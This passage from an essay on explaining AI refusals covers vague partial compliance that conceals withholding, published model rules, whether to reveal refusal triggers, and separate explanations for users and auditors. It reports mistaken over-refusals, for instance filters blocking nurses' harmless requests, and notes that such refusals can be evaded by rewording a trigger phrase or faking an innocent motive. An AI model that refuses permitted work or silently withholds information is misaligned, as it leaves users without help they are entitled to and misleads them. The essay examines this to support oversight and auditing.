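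That rule conflicts with partial compliance, the kind of refusal that users in Zheng and colleagues' study liked most. These responses gave deliberately vague, general information and didn't say that the model was refusing anything. They left people more satisfied than a flat refusal did, but someone who doesn't know that a model has held something back has no reason to add context, appeal or look elsewhere. A model could give the same general information and say that it is leaving out the details. The closest response the study tested, which declined openly and suggested related information, got lower ratings than partial compliance.

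OpenAI puts more emphasis on publishing the rules themselves. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) says that OpenAI provides transparency primarily through that document, and that it will provide more when it adapts a model's behaviour in significant ways, for example because of local laws. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), also from OpenAI, presents the document as a public framework that outsiders can examine and help to shape.

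Public rules help auditors, who can compare a refusal with the standard the model was supposed to follow. They are less useful to someone who has just been refused and doesn't know which rule applied. The published rules may also be incomplete. Anthropic says it may give Claude further guidelines on subjects such as cybersecurity and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), so a refusal can depend on more than the constitution.

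Models also don't follow the published rules every time. On OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Model Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. OpenAI encourages but does not require companies that build products on its models to follow the Model Spec's transparency principles. A housing agency's chatbot could run on a well-documented model and still give the family only one of the two reasons.

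### Whether to name the trigger

The best argument for withholding the exact trigger of a refusal is that naming it also tells people how to avoid it. Zhou and colleagues ended many mistaken refusals by rewriting only the phrase that had caused them. Someone with a harmful request could try the same thing, or could just as easily fake the context. When Zheng and colleagues told nine models about a user's motive, the models often complied with ambiguous requests if the motive was innocent and refused if it was malicious. A refusal that explains which purpose would be acceptable therefore helps honest users state their purpose, but it also helps dishonest users invent one.

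Arunkumar accepts this argument for access control, where a full list of reasons can help an attacker probe the policy. For benefits, he thinks the case for disclosure is stronger, because an applicant who is told only one of several reasons may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again, losing time and benefits. He recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions list every reason, or at least indicate that there is more than one.

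A rough calculation shows what each policy protects. Suppose a system bases its decisions on ten yes-or-no facts, and three of them are separate reasons for a denial. After the first denial:

- With all three reasons, a person needs one more attempt.
- With one reason at a time, they need three.
- With no reasons, someone who tries every single change, then every pair, then every set of three could need 10 + 45 + 120 = 175.

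Giving one reason at a time protects very little. An attacker's software can make three attempts in seconds, while a family has to repeat the whole application each time. Giving no reasons does slow an attacker down, but limiting the number of attempts would too, and would let the system be more open with honest users.

An honest user rarely needs to know exactly what triggered a refusal. It helps her to know the general kind of concern, whether other reasons apply, and how to challenge the decision. An auditor needs much more detail. For example, to find out whether a filter blocks harmless requests from nurses because of a particular word, he has to know which word triggered it.

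So it makes sense to give users and overseers different explanations, as long as the difference is only in how much they contain. One reasonable division would be:

| What made the decision | What the user hears | What the overseer can also see |
|---|---|---|
| The model | That it is declining, the general concern, and any context that could properly change the answer | The full exchange, and results from rerunning it with different wording |
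| A filter | That a filter blocked the request, the category, and how to appeal | The text that triggered it, its score and its version |
| Benefit rules | Every reason, and which facts the applicant could change | The application, the rules and the computed reasons |
| Access rules | Whether more than one reason applies, and whom to ask | Every reason, and the changes that would reverse the decision |

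The user's version could give a false reason for the refusal. For example, a company could tell people that a request was unsafe when its real concern was cost, and the user would have no way to find out. Auditors should therefore see both the user's version and the full record, and check that everything the user was told also appears in the record.

For rule-based systems, a program can do much of that work, including testing whether the advice would succeed. For a model's own refusals, auditors can remove the stated concern from the request, rerun it, and see whether the model complies. If it still refuses, there may be another reason the user wasn't told, or the stated concern may have played no part.
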